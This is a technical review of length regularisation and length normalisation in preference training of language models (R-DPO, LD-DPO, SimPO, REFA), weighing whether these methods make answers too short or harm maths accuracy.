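Another method in the same comparison is harder to reconcile with the brevity explanation. RRHF combines a ranking loss with ordinary training on the chosen responses. Llama-3-Instruct gave shorter answers after RRHF (1,805 characters) than after R-DPO, yet it scored 66.1% on GSM8K. These lengths come from general requests, and the paper doesn't report the lengths of the GSM8K solutions, which are needed to test the explanation. Meng and colleagues also tuned the learning rate separately for each method, so α may not be the only difference between the DPO and R-DPO models.

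They suggest four possible explanations for the decline, none of which involves length. The first three are the training data, the training settings, and a mismatch in the chat template, the formatting that marks who is speaking. The fourth is that preference training can widen the gap between two responses without making the chosen one more probable. This matters in mathematics, where changing one token can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

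*Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) leaves the same uncertainty. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model in three rounds. The first used existing responses from a public dataset and no length term. The other two used new answers from the latest model and a length term with an α of 0.02. Average length on AlpacaEval 2 stayed near 2,000 characters, whereas it reached about 5,600 without the term. GSM8K accuracy fell from 73.7% to 66.4% in the second round, when the length term was introduced, and to 65.8% in the third. Answers to general requests hardly changed in length, so brevity is not an obvious cause of the drop. But the team doesn't report GSM8K accuracy for the version trained without the length term, so the term's effect can't be separated from that of the extra rounds.

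### Reports of answers that are too short

Direct reports of R-DPO models writing too little are scarce. The nearest comes from Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, who used R-DPO as a comparison for their own method, LD-DPO. They trained on UltraFeedback with α at 0.05 and β at 0.1. For the three models they had tuned from raw versions themselves, MT-Bench gave these average lengths in tokens and scores out of 10:

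| Model | Start | DPO | R-DPO | LD-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 170 tokens, 5.51 | 191 tokens, 5.67 | 150 tokens, 5.45 | 154 tokens, 5.83 |
| Llama-3-8B | 156 tokens, 6.08 | 178 tokens, 6.38 | 137 tokens, 6.18 | 153 tokens, 6.45 |
| Qwen2-7B | 160 tokens, 6.30 | 181 tokens, 6.73 | 137 tokens, 6.16 | 163 tokens, 6.80 |

All three R-DPO models wrote 12 to 14% less than the models they started from and scored below DPO. Two also scored below their starting models. These results are consistent with overcorrection. For Llama-2, the largest drops relative to DPO were in reasoning, from 4.95 to 3.80, and roleplay, from 7.05 to 5.90. For Qwen2, the largest was in coding, from 5.00 to 3.95. But each of these categories has only ten questions, and the judge may have preferred longer answers. Nobody checked whether the short answers left out anything the questions required.

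Brevity alone probably doesn't explain why R-DPO did worse than LD-DPO. On Llama-2, LD-DPO's answers were four tokens longer than R-DPO's and scored 0.38 higher. On AlpacaEval 2, Llama-3 trained with LD-DPO averaged 144 tokens and had a length-controlled win rate of 16.8%, compared with 155 tokens and 12.2% for R-DPO. R-DPO may have done worse because its length term was weighted so heavily that training ignored most of the pairs in which the longer answer was preferred, but Liu, Bai and colleagues didn't test this.

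The same α did no such harm to models that their developers had already tuned. R-DPO had a higher length-controlled win rate than DPO on all three Instruct versions. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, its AlpacaEval answers were 19% shorter than DPO's, a far larger reduction than in Meng and colleagues' experiment, yet GSM8K accuracy rose from 82.6% before preference training to 83.5%. This is further evidence that short answers did not cause the earlier GSM8K losses. The same model's starting accuracy was also 14 points higher than Meng and colleagues had measured, so the way each team ran the test affected the scores.

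The training data may explain why R-DPO shortened the Instruct models' answers less than the Base models' in Meng and colleagues' experiment. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the responses in that experiment's Llama-3 training data, which they reused in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*. In the Base data, which came from a mixture of models, chosen responses averaged 269 tokens and rejected ones 235. In the Instruct data, both responses in each pair came from the model itself, and the averages were 357 and 366. Answers from a single model probably differ less in length within each pair, so the penalty would have less effect. Liu, Bai and colleagues used UltraFeedback's original pairs for their Instruct models too, and R-DPO shortened those models' answers much more.

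No single threshold for α applies to every experiment. On the Base version of Llama-3-8B, Liu, Bai and colleagues set α to 0.05, and R-DPO's AlpacaEval answers were 34% shorter than DPO's. Meng and colleagues used an α at least that high, but their answers were only 3.5% shorter. Liu, Bai and colleagues trained on batches of 32 pairs and Meng and colleagues on batches of 128, so the first team's models received about four times as many updates from a similar amount of data. The teams' values of β may also have differed. None of these teams published a series of R-DPO models that differed only in α, so the point at which R-DPO starts to overcorrect is unknown.

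### LD-DPO

LD-DPO doesn't charge for each token. Instead it gives less weight to the part of the longer response that extends past the end of the shorter one. If the shorter response has m tokens, and p is the probability the model gives each token, the log-probability of the longer response becomes

$$\ln \hat{\pi}(y \mid x) = \sum_{i \le m} \ln p_i \;+\; \lambda \sum_{i > m} \ln p_i$$

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. The paper calls it α, but lower values correct more, the opposite of R-DPO's α. At 1 the method is ordinary DPO, and at 0 it ignores everything after token m. If every token has a log-probability of −0.5, a 300-token response totals −150 and a 200-token one totals −100. Setting λ to 0.5 changes the longer response's total to −125, and setting it to 0 changes it to −100, which removes the difference due to length.

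Liu, Bai and colleagues justify this by differentiating DPO's loss with respect to the probability of each response. A longer response has a much lower probability and a proportionally larger derivative, so they conclude that DPO concentrates on whichever response is longer. But the two derivatives are equal in size when taken with respect to log-probabilities, which weakens the argument. Meng and colleagues explain the same tendency more simply. A longer response adds more tokens' gradients to the update, so it can dominate.

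The method shortened answers by roughly 10 to 40% relative to DPO across six models, and it had the highest length-controlled win rate of the methods tested on every model. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, average length on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 393 tokens to 308, while the win rate rose from 40.2% to 44.0%. Applying the lower weight only to chosen responses, or only to rejected ones, shortened answers about half as much and raised the win rate less.

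Liu, Bai and colleagues did publish results for a range of λ values. As they lowered λ from 1 to 0.5 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, answers got much shorter and scores rose. Below 0.5, length changed little but scores fell, which they attribute to λ removing real preferences along with the length bias. This was also overcorrection, but the harm came from what the model failed to learn, since answers hardly got any shorter. The best λ ranged from 0.3 for Llama-2-13B-Chat to 0.6 for Qwen2-7B-Instruct. Their comparison with R-DPO is therefore somewhat unfair, because they tried a range of values for λ but kept R-DPO's α at 0.05.

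The shorter answers didn't reduce reasoning accuracy compared with DPO. On ProofWriter, a test of logical deduction from stated facts and rules, LD-DPO beat DPO on all six models and beat the starting model on five. Its largest gain over a starting model was on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where accuracy rose from 55.2% to 58.7%. DPO reached 56.1% on that model and R-DPO reached 57.2%. On GSM8K, LD-DPO's accuracy stayed within 1.5 points of DPO's on every model.

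One of the paper's examples states that Anne is cold and that cold people are furry, and asks whether Anne is furry. The DPO model worked this out in its first step, but then went through six more statements about other people and rules and finally answered that the question couldn't be settled. Its answer took 231 tokens. The LD-DPO model combined the two relevant statements and answered correctly in 43 tokens.

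## Does SimPO's length normalization make answers too short?

There is little published evidence that SimPO makes answers too short, although some researchers have called its answers terse. SimPO is a preference objective that divides each response's log-probability by the number of tokens in the response. In the paper that introduced it, Meng and colleagues found that models trained with SimPO gave longer answers than models trained with DPO in three of four settings. Normalization probably does shorten answers compared with the same objective without it, but nobody has shown that the shorter answers leave out what users need. A badly chosen margin or learning rate can also damage a model trained with SimPO, but that is a separate problem from short answers.

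### How SimPO scores an answer

Unlike DPO, SimPO has no reference model. Its implicit reward is the average log-probability of the response's tokens, multiplied by a constant β. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ln \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\ln \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\ln \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

The constant γ is a target margin, the amount by which the chosen response's score should exceed the rejected one's. A pair still influences training after its gap passes γ, but less and less as the gap grows.

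Suppose β is 2, γ is 1, and the tokens of the chosen and rejected responses have average log-probabilities of −0.8 and −1.0. Multiplying by β gives scores of −1.6 and −2.0. The gap of 0.4 is 0.6 short of the margin γ, so the loss is about 1.04. To reach the margin, the averages have to differ by γ/β = 0.5, which makes a typical chosen token e^0.5 ≈ 1.65 times as probable as a typical rejected one. The same averages give the same loss whether the responses have 50 tokens or 500.

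For a single pair, the gradient is

$$\nabla \mathcal{L} = -\beta\, w\left(\frac{1}{|y_w|}\nabla \ln \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y_l|}\nabla \ln \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\right)$$

The weight w lies between 0 and 1 and is largest when the model scores the rejected response above the chosen one. In SimPO, each token has a coefficient of β/|y|. When β is 2, that is 0.05 for a token in a 40-token response and 0.005 in a 400-token one. In DPO, the coefficient is β for every token. If all tokens have equal gradients before this scaling, a 400-token response changes a DPO model ten times as much as a 40-token response, but the two change a SimPO model equally.

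This reduces the influence of long responses. Compared with DPO, training moves the model less strongly towards a long chosen response and less strongly away from a long rejected one. This comparison does not in itself favour short answers.

### Why divide by length?

An objective with no reference model goes wrong if it uses total log-probabilities. If responses of 200 and 300 tokens both average −1 per token, their totals are −200 and −300. With β at 0.1 and no margin, the longer response scores 10 points lower. The pair then starts with a weight of 0.99995 if raters chose the longer response and 0.00005 if they chose the shorter one, so the model learns almost entirely from pairs in which the longer response won. (R-DPO with an α of 0.1 reverses the two weights.) DPO avoids the problem because the reference model also gives the longer response a low probability, and the two models' log-probabilities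 cancel at the start of training. SimPO has no reference model, so it needs to divide by length to remove this effect.

Meng and colleagues found the expected pattern in models they trained on UltraFeedback. On held-out responses, the correlation between length and average log-probability was 0.82 for SimPO without length normalization, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO, which is close to the value before preference training. The version without normalization also tended to score the chosen response below the rejected one when the chosen response was shorter. These correlations describe how models score existing text and don't predict how much a model writes. DPO's answers were mostly shorter than SimPO's despite DPO's higher correlation.

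Malladi (2024), in *The Hidden Infinity in Preference Learning*, offers a different rationale, which starts from the judge. Many preference datasets use a language model as the rater, and for some such models the reward grows in a straight line with length. Malladi assumes that the judge's reward is exactly proportional to length:

$$r_{\mathrm{judge}}(x,y) = |y| \cdot r^*(x,y)$$

The developer wants to maximize r\*, the reward per token. Using the average log-probability as r\* in a Bradley–Terry style loss gives SimPO's objective without β and γ. The title refers to a related problem, which is that a language model can give a little probability to endlessly long texts. The constant Z(x) in DPO's derivation may then not exist unless something limits length or makes the reward shrink as length grows.

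Malladi acknowledges that she worked backwards from normalization to this justification for it. She calls the derivation hand-wavy and says there is no reason to believe that r\* follows the Bradley–Terry model. The assumption of proportionality also matters. Suppose a judge gives a 100-token answer 2 points and a 200-token answer 3 points because the second contains more useful information. The longer answer scores lower per token, at 0.015 against 0.020, so dividing the judge's rewards by length would overcorrect. But SimPO divides the model's log-probabilities and leaves the labels alone, so the longer answer is still the chosen one and training still raises its score relative to the other.

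Length normalization predates SimPO. RRHF used average log-probabilities in 2023, though *AlphaPO* (2025) credits the idea to ORPO, a 2024 method that, like SimPO, has no reference model. *AlphaPO* also says that SimPO's success led the developers of the Tulu models to adopt length normalization.

### Are SimPO's answers shorter than DPO's?

Meng and colleagues report these average lengths and raw win rates:

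| Model | AlpacaEval 2 length, DPO | SimPO | Arena-Hard length, DPO | SimPO | AlpacaEval 2 raw win rate, DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 1,477 | 1,868 | 628 | 699 | 12.5% | 20.8% |
| Mistral-Instruct | 1,808 | 2,193 | 518 | 539 | 24.9% | 34.8% |
| Llama-3-Base | 1,585 | 1,795 | 563 | 704 | 15.5% | 20.3% |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 1,883 | 1,825 | 528 | 504 | 37.9% | 40.5% |

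The paper doesn't state the units for its lengths. AlpacaEval counts characters, and the Arena-Hard figures are probably tokens, so the two sets aren't comparable. The 393 tokens that Liu, Bai and colleagues measured for their DPO version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct would also be close to 1,900 characters.

On AlpacaEval 2, SimPO's answers were 13 to 26% longer than DPO's for three models and 3% shorter for the fourth. The pattern was the same on Arena-Hard, with increases of 4 to 25% and a decrease of 5%. The three models with longer answers also wrote more than they had before preference training. Extra length may even explain some of SimPO's success with Mistral-Instruct, whose length-controlled win rate (32.1%) was lower than its raw one (34.8%).

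SimPO shortened answers most clearly in a later experiment, where a better reward model relabelled the data for Llama-3-Instruct. Answers averaged 1,777 characters with SimPO, 2,000 with DPO and 1,920 with neither. SimPO and DPO had the same raw win rate, 47.5%, but SimPO's length-controlled rate was higher, at 53.7% against 48.2%. Since the judge favours longer answers, the tie in raw win rate suggests that SimPO's answers lost little of value by being 11% shorter than DPO's.

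Human voters also favoured one SimPO model. After SimPO training, Google's Gemma-2-9B-it gave longer answers (1,833 characters, up from 1,571) and rose from 36th to 25th place on Chatbot Arena, the highest rank at the time for any model with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

It's easy to mistake concision for a fault, as one of the paper's examples shows. A user asks what language people in Argentina speak. The SimPO version of Llama-3-Base replies in one sentence that the official language is Spanish, in a variety similar to those of neighbouring countries. This contains everything the user asked for, but Meng and colleagues present it as inferior to the answer from the SimPO version of Llama-3-Instruct, which adds a numbered list on pronouns, slang and pronunciation. Length normalization doesn't explain the difference between the two answers, because both models had the same objective.

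### Who calls SimPO terse?

Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024) argue in *REFA* that a length-normalized loss rewards a model for ending rejected answers early. They plot the lengths of answers from three methods and contrast the "terseness of SimPO" with the possible verbosity of InfoNCA. Their own method, REFA, falls between the two.

This describes SimPO relative to REFA, which includes a term that discourages early endings, so SimPO could write less than REFA without writing too little. REFA did have a higher raw win rate on Llama-3-Instruct, at 50.7% against 40.5% for SimPO. But Gupta and colleagues took the SimPO result from the original SimPO paper, and they trained REFA with a different reward model and four responses per prompt instead of two. The 10-point difference therefore can't show that SimPO's answers were too short.

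A single example in Liao, Zheng and colleagues' *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) comes closest to documenting an omission. The paper introduces RMiPO, a version of SimPO that adjusts the margin for each pair. In the example, the instruction was to revise an existing prompt to cover more cultures and political views. SimPO's Mistral-Base model replied with one 22-word sentence saying that the finished piece should represent several perspectives and remain engaging, but didn't write a new prompt. The RMiPO model wrote one with at least three cultures and a list of themes to discuss.

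SimPO's reply does look incomplete, but the instruction asks for a revised prompt without including the original. Length normalization is an unlikely cause because RMiPO normalizes in exactly the same way. The team also chose the example to show its own method's strengths, so it is weak evidence of how often SimPO leaves things out.

### What happens without normalization?

Meng and colleagues trained two Mistral models without length normalization and found that normalization had shortened answers in three of four comparisons. On AlpacaEval 2, removing it lengthened Mistral-Base's answers from 1,868 to 2,345 characters but shortened Mistral-Instruct's from 2,193 to 2,067. On Arena-Hard, removing it lengthened both models' answers, by 22% and 26%.

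The longer answers were much worse. Mistral-Base's length-controlled win rate fell from 21.5% to 11.9%, and Mistral-Instruct's fell from 32.1% to 19.1%. Their raw win rates also fell, to 13.2% and 19.7%. The team found long, repetitive passages in the outputs, so most of the text that normalization removed was probably not worth having.

CPO, an existing method, is a less extreme comparison. It uses total log-probabilities and adds supervised training on the chosen responses. Its AlpacaEval answers were 19 to 48% longer than SimPO's on three of the four models and 2% shorter on Mistral-Base. Its length-controlled win rate was lower than SimPO's on all four.

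Another team found much less harm from removing normalization. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaDPO*, trained their own SimPO models with and without it and obtained these AlpacaEval 2 win rates:

| Model | Length-controlled, with | Without | Raw, with | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Instruct | 30.2% | 30.5% | 32.1% | 38.2% |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 43.8% | 42.4% | 38.0% | 40.4% |
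| Llama-3-Instruct, better labels | 55.6% | 49.2% | 49.6% | 52.6% |
| Gemma-2-Instruct | 72.4% | 71.2% | 65.0% | 69.9% |

Without length normalization, SimPO's raw win rate was 2 to 6 points higher on all four models. The same happened with AlphaDPO, the team's modified version of SimPO. Length-controlled win rates mostly fell or barely changed. Longer answers would produce this pattern if the judge favours length, but the paper doesn't report answer lengths.

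These results are the best evidence that length normalization might have a downside. The judge may have preferred the answers from models trained without normalization because they contained more information, but its bias towards longer answers could produce the same results. Nobody has checked whether the models trained with normalization left out anything the instructions required.

The two teams' results for Mistral-Instruct are hard to reconcile. Removing normalization lowered the length-controlled win rate by 13 points in one experiment and didn't lower it in the other. The value of β may explain the difference. SimPO's usual β of 2 to 2.5 suits log-probabilities averaged over tokens. If β stays at 2.5 when the score becomes a total, a 100-token difference in length, at a log-probability of −1 per token, shifts the gap between the two answers' scores by 250, which outweighs everything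 else. With β at 0.01, the shift is only 1. Neither team says what β it used without normalization, so Meng and colleagues may have tested a poorly tuned version.

Liao and colleagues' 2026 comparison of results with and without length normalization mixes two teams' models, so it isn't a second confirmation that removing normalization does little harm. On Mistral-Instruct, they list SimPO at 32.1% with normalization and 30.5% without. Their main SimPO results match the original paper's, but their figures without normalization for DPO, SimPO and AlphaDPO match those in the AlphaDPO paper almost digit for digit. The mismatch is clearest for DPO, which has no length normalization to remove, yet its length-controlled win rate on Mistral-Instruct is 26.8% in one table and 20.3% in the other.

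In new results for RMiPO itself, removing length normalization lowered the length-controlled win rate from 38.1% to 33.7% on Mistral-Instruct and from 49.1% to 44.4% on Llama-3-Instruct. The raw win rate rose by 1.8 points on Mistral-Instruct and fell by 3.2 on Llama-3-Instruct. These losses are larger than most of those in the AlphaDPO experiments and far smaller than those in SimPO's original test.

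Length normalization doesn't always help. Meng and colleagues also added it to DPO, which raised Mistral-Base's length-controlled win rate from 15.1% to 21.0% but lowered Mistral-Instruct's from 26.8% to 21.7%. They point out that the Base data had a strong length bias, whereas chosen and rejected responses in the Instruct data had similar lengths. For Mistral-Instruct, normalization may have corrected for a bias that wasn't there. Its raw win rate also fell, from 24.9% to 20.9%, but without the answers' lengths we can't tell whether they became too short.

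### What happens when the margin is too large?

SimPO's margin γ is more likely to cause trouble than its length normalization. When Meng and colleagues raised γ in tests on Mistral-Base, the model got better at ranking held-out pairs, but its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose at first and then fell. The chosen responses also became less probable, and the team warns that this can eventually make the model's output degenerate. Wu and colleagues saw the same drop in probability when they raised γ.

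A chosen response can become less probable during training because the loss depends only on the difference between its score and the rejected response's score. Suppose the chosen and rejected responses start at average log-probabilities of −0.8 and −1.0, and training moves them to −1.2 and −2.0. With β at 2, the gap between the scores grows from 0.4 to 1.6, so the loss falls. But a typical token of the chosen response is only two-thirds as probable as before. The lost probability goes to other texts, which could be short, long or incoherent because the loss doesn't control what they are.

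SimPO has no reference model to limit this drift, as DPO does, so it relies on a small learning rate and varied training data. Meng and colleagues saw no collapse when they tuned the method properly, and their models stayed fairly close to the starting ones. They acknowledge that a SimPO model could in principle reach a low loss while writing badly.

A falling win rate at high γ isn't evidence that the answers are too short. The SimPO paper doesn't report answer lengths for different values of γ, and the broken outputs it describes, from models without length normalization, were long and repetitive. Repetitive or truncated answers could each lower the win rate, and the two problems need different fixes.

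Setting γ to zero also has a cost. Mistral-Base's length-controlled win rate fell from 21.5% to 16.8%, though Mistral-Instruct's fell only from 32.1% to 30.9%. The paper recommends a β of 2.0 to 2.5 and a γ of 0.5 to 1.5, but its own best settings sometimes fall outside these ranges:

| Model | β | γ | γ/β | Probability ratio per token at the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.80 | 2.2 |
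| Mistral-Instruct | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 1.1 |
| Llama-3-Base | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.56 | 1.8 |
| Llama-3-Instruct, better labels | 10 | 3 | 0.30 | 1.3 |

The last column is calculated from the formula. γ is hard to judge without β. A γ of 3 looks extreme beside the recommended range, but with a β of 10 it requires a smaller difference per token than most of the other settings. With a β of 2, the same γ would require a typical chosen token to be about 4.5 times as probable as a typical rejected one.

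### SimPO's losses in mathematics

SimPO lowered accuracy on GSM8K for all four of the original models, and on two of them it did clearly worse than DPO.

| Model | Before preference training | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 28.1% | 21.8% | 22.2% |
| Mistral-Instruct | 40.5% | 40.3% | 35.3% |
| Llama-3-Base | 46.3% | 38.7% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 68.7% | 49.8% | 50.7% |

As with R-DPO, there is little sign that omitted reasoning steps caused these losses. The paper doesn't report the length of the GSM8K solutions, but on general requests three of the four models wrote more than before, including Mistral-Base, which wrote twice as much. The fourth, Llama-3-Instruct, wrote 5% less and lost 18 points.

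The learning rate explains much more. After users complained that the released Llama models had become worse at mathematics and general knowledge, Meng and colleagues retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct at lower learning rates. They tested the retrained models with a different evaluation setup, so the GSM8K scores don't match those above. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Learning rate | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | GSM8K | MMLU |
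|---|---|---|---|
| Before SimPO | 26.0% | 78.5% | 61.7% |
| 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8% | 77.9% | 62.6% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6% | 77.0% | 62.3% |
| 10⁻⁶ (released model) | 53.7% | 57.4% | 54.9% |

All three versions used length normalization. Halving the learning rate from 10⁻⁶ reduced the GSM8K loss from 21 points to 1.5, so normalization alone can't have caused most of it. The fall in MMLU also suggests that the released model had lost some knowledge, since multiple-choice questions don't require long answers. Gemma-2-9B-it was much more robust. Its GSM8K accuracy was 87.4% before SimPO and 87.4% to 88.3% afterwards at all three learning rates the team tried.

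Another remedy is to add a supervised loss that directly rewards the model for making the chosen response more probable, which counteracts the drop in probability that a large margin can cause. On the version of Llama-3-Instruct with better labels, this raised GSM8K accuracy from 55.7% to 64.1%, recovering about two-thirds of what SimPO had lost. But the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 53.7% to 41.4%, and the raw win rate fell from 47.5% to 36.5%. In this experiment, the lower learning rate worked better because it preserved nearly all of the math accuracy and gave up less of the improvement in general answers.

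## Can a length-normalized loss be satisfied by ending bad answers early?

A length-normalized loss is usually lower when the rejected answer is shorter, so ending bad answers early would lower the loss. In ordinary preference training, though, the rejected answers are already written, so the model can't shorten them. Gupta and colleagues argue that models still learn to end answers early because of this loophole, which they call the URSLA shortcut. Their proof doesn't establish this, and their evidence for early endings is indirect.

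### The argument

The first premise is that longer coherent text is easier to predict per token, because words become less surprising once a line of thought is established. Gupta and colleagues report verifying this for the models they used, but warn that it may not hold for incoherent text, adversarial prompts or unfamiliar subjects.

Other measurements support the premise. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, averaged the log-probability at each token position across the responses in UltraFeedback's test set and found that early tokens were much less probable than later ones. The moderate correlation that Meng and colleagues found between length and SimPO's average log-probability also supports the premise.

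The second premise is that a length-normalized loss falls when the rejected answer's average log-probability falls. Together, the premises imply that a shorter rejected answer gives a lower loss.

Suppose a chosen and a rejected answer both average a log-probability of −0.8 per token, but the rejected answer would average −1.2 if it stopped after 50 of its 200 tokens. With β at 2 and γ at 1, stopping early lowers the rejected answer's score from −1.6 to −2.4. This widens the chosen answer's margin by 0.8 and reduces the SimPO loss from 1.31 to 0.80. The model has learned nothing about quality, because the first 50 tokens are the same as before.

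The appendix turns this into a lemma. Let u be the average uncertainty per token of a rejected answer, which is its average log-probability with the sign reversed. Then

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial |y_l|} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial u} \cdot \frac{\partial u}{\partial |y_l|} > 0$$

The loss falls as uncertainty about the rejected answer rises, and that uncertainty falls as the answer gets longer. Both factors on the right are therefore negative and their product is positive, so shortening the rejected answer lowers the loss.

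The lemma depends on the first premise, which Gupta and colleagues state as a conjecture. They conjecture only that some set of responses becomes easier to predict with length, but the lemma requires the rejected answers to belong to that set.

### Can training shorten a rejected answer?

A bigger gap between the lemma and the conclusion is that the lemma differentiates the loss with respect to the answer's length, but training changes the model's parameters. In offline training, the rejected answer is a fixed text in a dataset, so a 200-token answer still has 200 tokens after every update. Only the probabilities the model assigns to those tokens can change.

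A shorter rejected answer in the dataset would therefore lower the loss without rewarding the model for brevity. The model would also learn less from the pair. In the example, cutting the answer reduces the pair's weight in the gradient from 0.73 to 0.55, because the pair counts as closer to solved.

The end-of-sequence token creates pressure in the opposite direction. When it counts as part of the response, which it usually does, training makes it less probable at the end of a rejected answer and more probable at the end of a chosen one. The shorter the rejected answer, the more strongly training discourages the model from stopping there. With β at 2, SimPO's per-token coefficient is 0.04 for the end-of-sequence token of a 50-token rejected answer and 0.01 for that of a 200-token chosen one.

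The shortcut is more plausible when the model writes new answers for each round of training, because the model then affects the length of later rejected answers. A model that ended its bad answers early would start the next round with a lower loss. But within each round, the gradient treats the texts as fixed, so it does not reward the model for having written a short bad answer. It makes that answer less probable, including its early ending. The model would have a direct incentive to end bad answers early only if the algorithm used the lower loss as a reward for the answers the model sampled.

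Training on a fixed dataset could still cause early endings as a side effect. When it lowers the probability of a rejected answer's tokens, some of that probability may shift to the end-of-sequence token, though nothing in the loss favours that token over the alternatives.

Gupta and colleagues trained REFA for three rounds on fresh samples, but compared it with SPPO, another iterative method. Testing for the shortcut would require running the same three rounds with and without REFA's protection against early endings.

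### Do models end their answers early?

The claim became stronger in the revision. According to the abstract of the first version, from December 2024, length normalization "can still incentivize length-based shortcuts". The November 2025 abstract presents the failure as something the paper demonstrates. But the case for truncation is still an inference from the lemma and from SimPO's shorter outputs.

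The paper's sample answers from SimPO are complete. One is a dinner invitation that gives the date, time, place and menu, asks for a reply, and ends with a signature. REFA's version signs off, adds a second signature, suggests including a GIF or emoji, and advises the user to adjust the tone. It is longer, but the SimPO answer didn't need the extra text.

The win rates don't clearly show that SimPO was cutting answers short either. If it were, preventing early endings should raise the raw win rate. On Mistral-Base and Mistral-Instruct, the main version of REFA had raw win rates of 20.4% and 34.6%, compared with 20.8% and 34.8% for SimPO. REFA did better on the Llama models, but it also trained on more responses per prompt.

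Experiments by other teams show that preference training can make a model either more or less likely to stop. *TD-DPO* (Lai, Lai and colleagues, 2026) used a fixed set of 912 preference pairs to train models to talk with autistic children without endorsing the children's mistakes. DPO made the model much less likely to stop where a reference answer stopped. Average output grew from 9.5 tokens to 17.8, and the rate of repeated four-word sequences rose from 1.0% to 4.1%.

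In the same experiment, SimPO instead shortened answers to an average of 7.9 tokens, 17% fewer than before preference training. Based on the coefficients above, we would expect longer answers, because the rejected responses in the training pairs were shorter on average than the chosen ones. But the SimPO model repeated itself less and endorsed fewer mistakes than before, so there is no sign that its answers stopped too soon.

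Abrupt endings can also occur without length normalization. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that including end-of-sequence and formatting tokens in the DPO loss could make a model repeat itself at the end of an answer or stop abruptly. Meta's researchers suspected that, because these tokens appear in both the chosen and the rejected response, the loss trained the model to make them both more and less likely, so they excluded the tokens from the loss.

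*One Byte, One Token* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing the shortcut because it combines length normalization with fresh samples. The researchers had converted a 27-billion-parameter model to read and write single bytes, and it had begun to repeat itself. To stop the repetition, they trained it on pairs of its own answers with a version of DPO that divides each implicit reward by the response's length. Mean output length rose from 1,198 tokens to 3,681, and accuracy on 300 GSM8K problems fell from 97.7% to 80.7%.

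A later round of the same project did produce reasoning that was too short. Of 252 answers with reasoning, 211 had fewer than 60 characters of it. Zhang and colleagues traced this to their rule for choosing pairs, which took the shortest suitable sample as the chosen response and so favoured samples that skipped the reasoning. Length normalization couldn't prevent this, because it doesn't change which response is labelled as chosen. The team then required the chosen response's reasoning to be at least a quarter as long as the rejected one's.

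### Controlling the end-of-sequence token

REFA adds a term to the loss that acts directly on the probability of ending an answer. Gupta and colleagues propose three versions. The first, the targeted regularizer, is meant to block the shortcut:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{target}} = \lambda \sum_{y} P_\theta(\mathrm{EOS\ at\ } |y|)\cdot \max\big(0,\; L_{\max} - |y|\big)$$

The sum covers all responses to one prompt, and L_max is the length of the longest one. P_θ(EOS at |y|) is the probability of the end-of-sequence token at the point where response y ends. The constant λ sets the strength of the term.

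Suppose the responses have 50 and 200 tokens, λ is 0.00005, and the model would end the short one with probability 0.9. The penalty is 0.00005 × 0.9 × 150 ≈ 0.007 for the short response and zero for the long one. The regularizer uses the same formula whether the short response is good or bad, so it discourages the model from stopping there even if raters preferred that response for being complete and direct. This could bring back the bias toward length that normalization was meant to remove.

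On Mistral-Base, answers got longer as λ increased. Win rates rose at first and were best overall at a moderate λ of about 0.00005. These results don't confirm that the shortcut exists, because the term lengthens answers regardless of why they were short. A judge that favors detailed answers may also score longer ones higher.

The second version makes answers shorter:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{indep}} = -\lambda \sum_{y} \ln P_\theta(\mathrm{EOS\ at\ } |y|)$$

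This penalizes the model for being unsure about stopping where the training response stopped. The term is 0.69λ for a response that the model would end with probability 0.5, and 0.11λ if the probability is 0.9. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, average length fell steadily as λ increased, while the length-controlled win rate peaked at a λ of about 0.1 and then declined. (The appendix describes the same results as both shorter and longer answers, but the formula and the main text agree that they got shorter.)

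The decline beyond 0.1 looks like overcorrection. Mild pressure to stop improved the answers, but stronger pressure made them shorter and worse. The win rate doesn't show whether the shorter answers left out anything users needed.

The third version aims for a budget of b tokens:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{budget}} = \lambda\left(\frac{1}{b}\sum_{t<b} P_\theta(\mathrm{EOS\ at\ } t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|y|-b}\sum_{t>b} P_\theta(\mathrm{EOS\ at\ } t)\right)$$

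The first sum penalizes any probability of stopping before the budget, and the second rewards stopping after it. Gupta and colleagues tried budgets of 128, 256, 384 and 512 tokens, and in each case the average length moved toward the budget as λ increased. The length-controlled win rate was highest at a moderate λ and fell when the budget was strictly enforced.

One budget can't suit every request, because the model pads an answer that needs 60 tokens to meet a budget of 512 and cuts content from one that needs 600 to meet a budget of 128. The training data contained responses both shorter and longer than the budgets, and with the larger budgets the model's answers sometimes clustered around two lengths.

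### Cutting both responses to the same length

Xiao and colleagues change the data instead of the loss. Their method, POET, removes the length difference in each pair by cutting the longer response to the length of the shorter one, then trains with DPO or SimPO as usual. They designed it to focus training on the opening of an answer, where a bad choice can spoil the rest.

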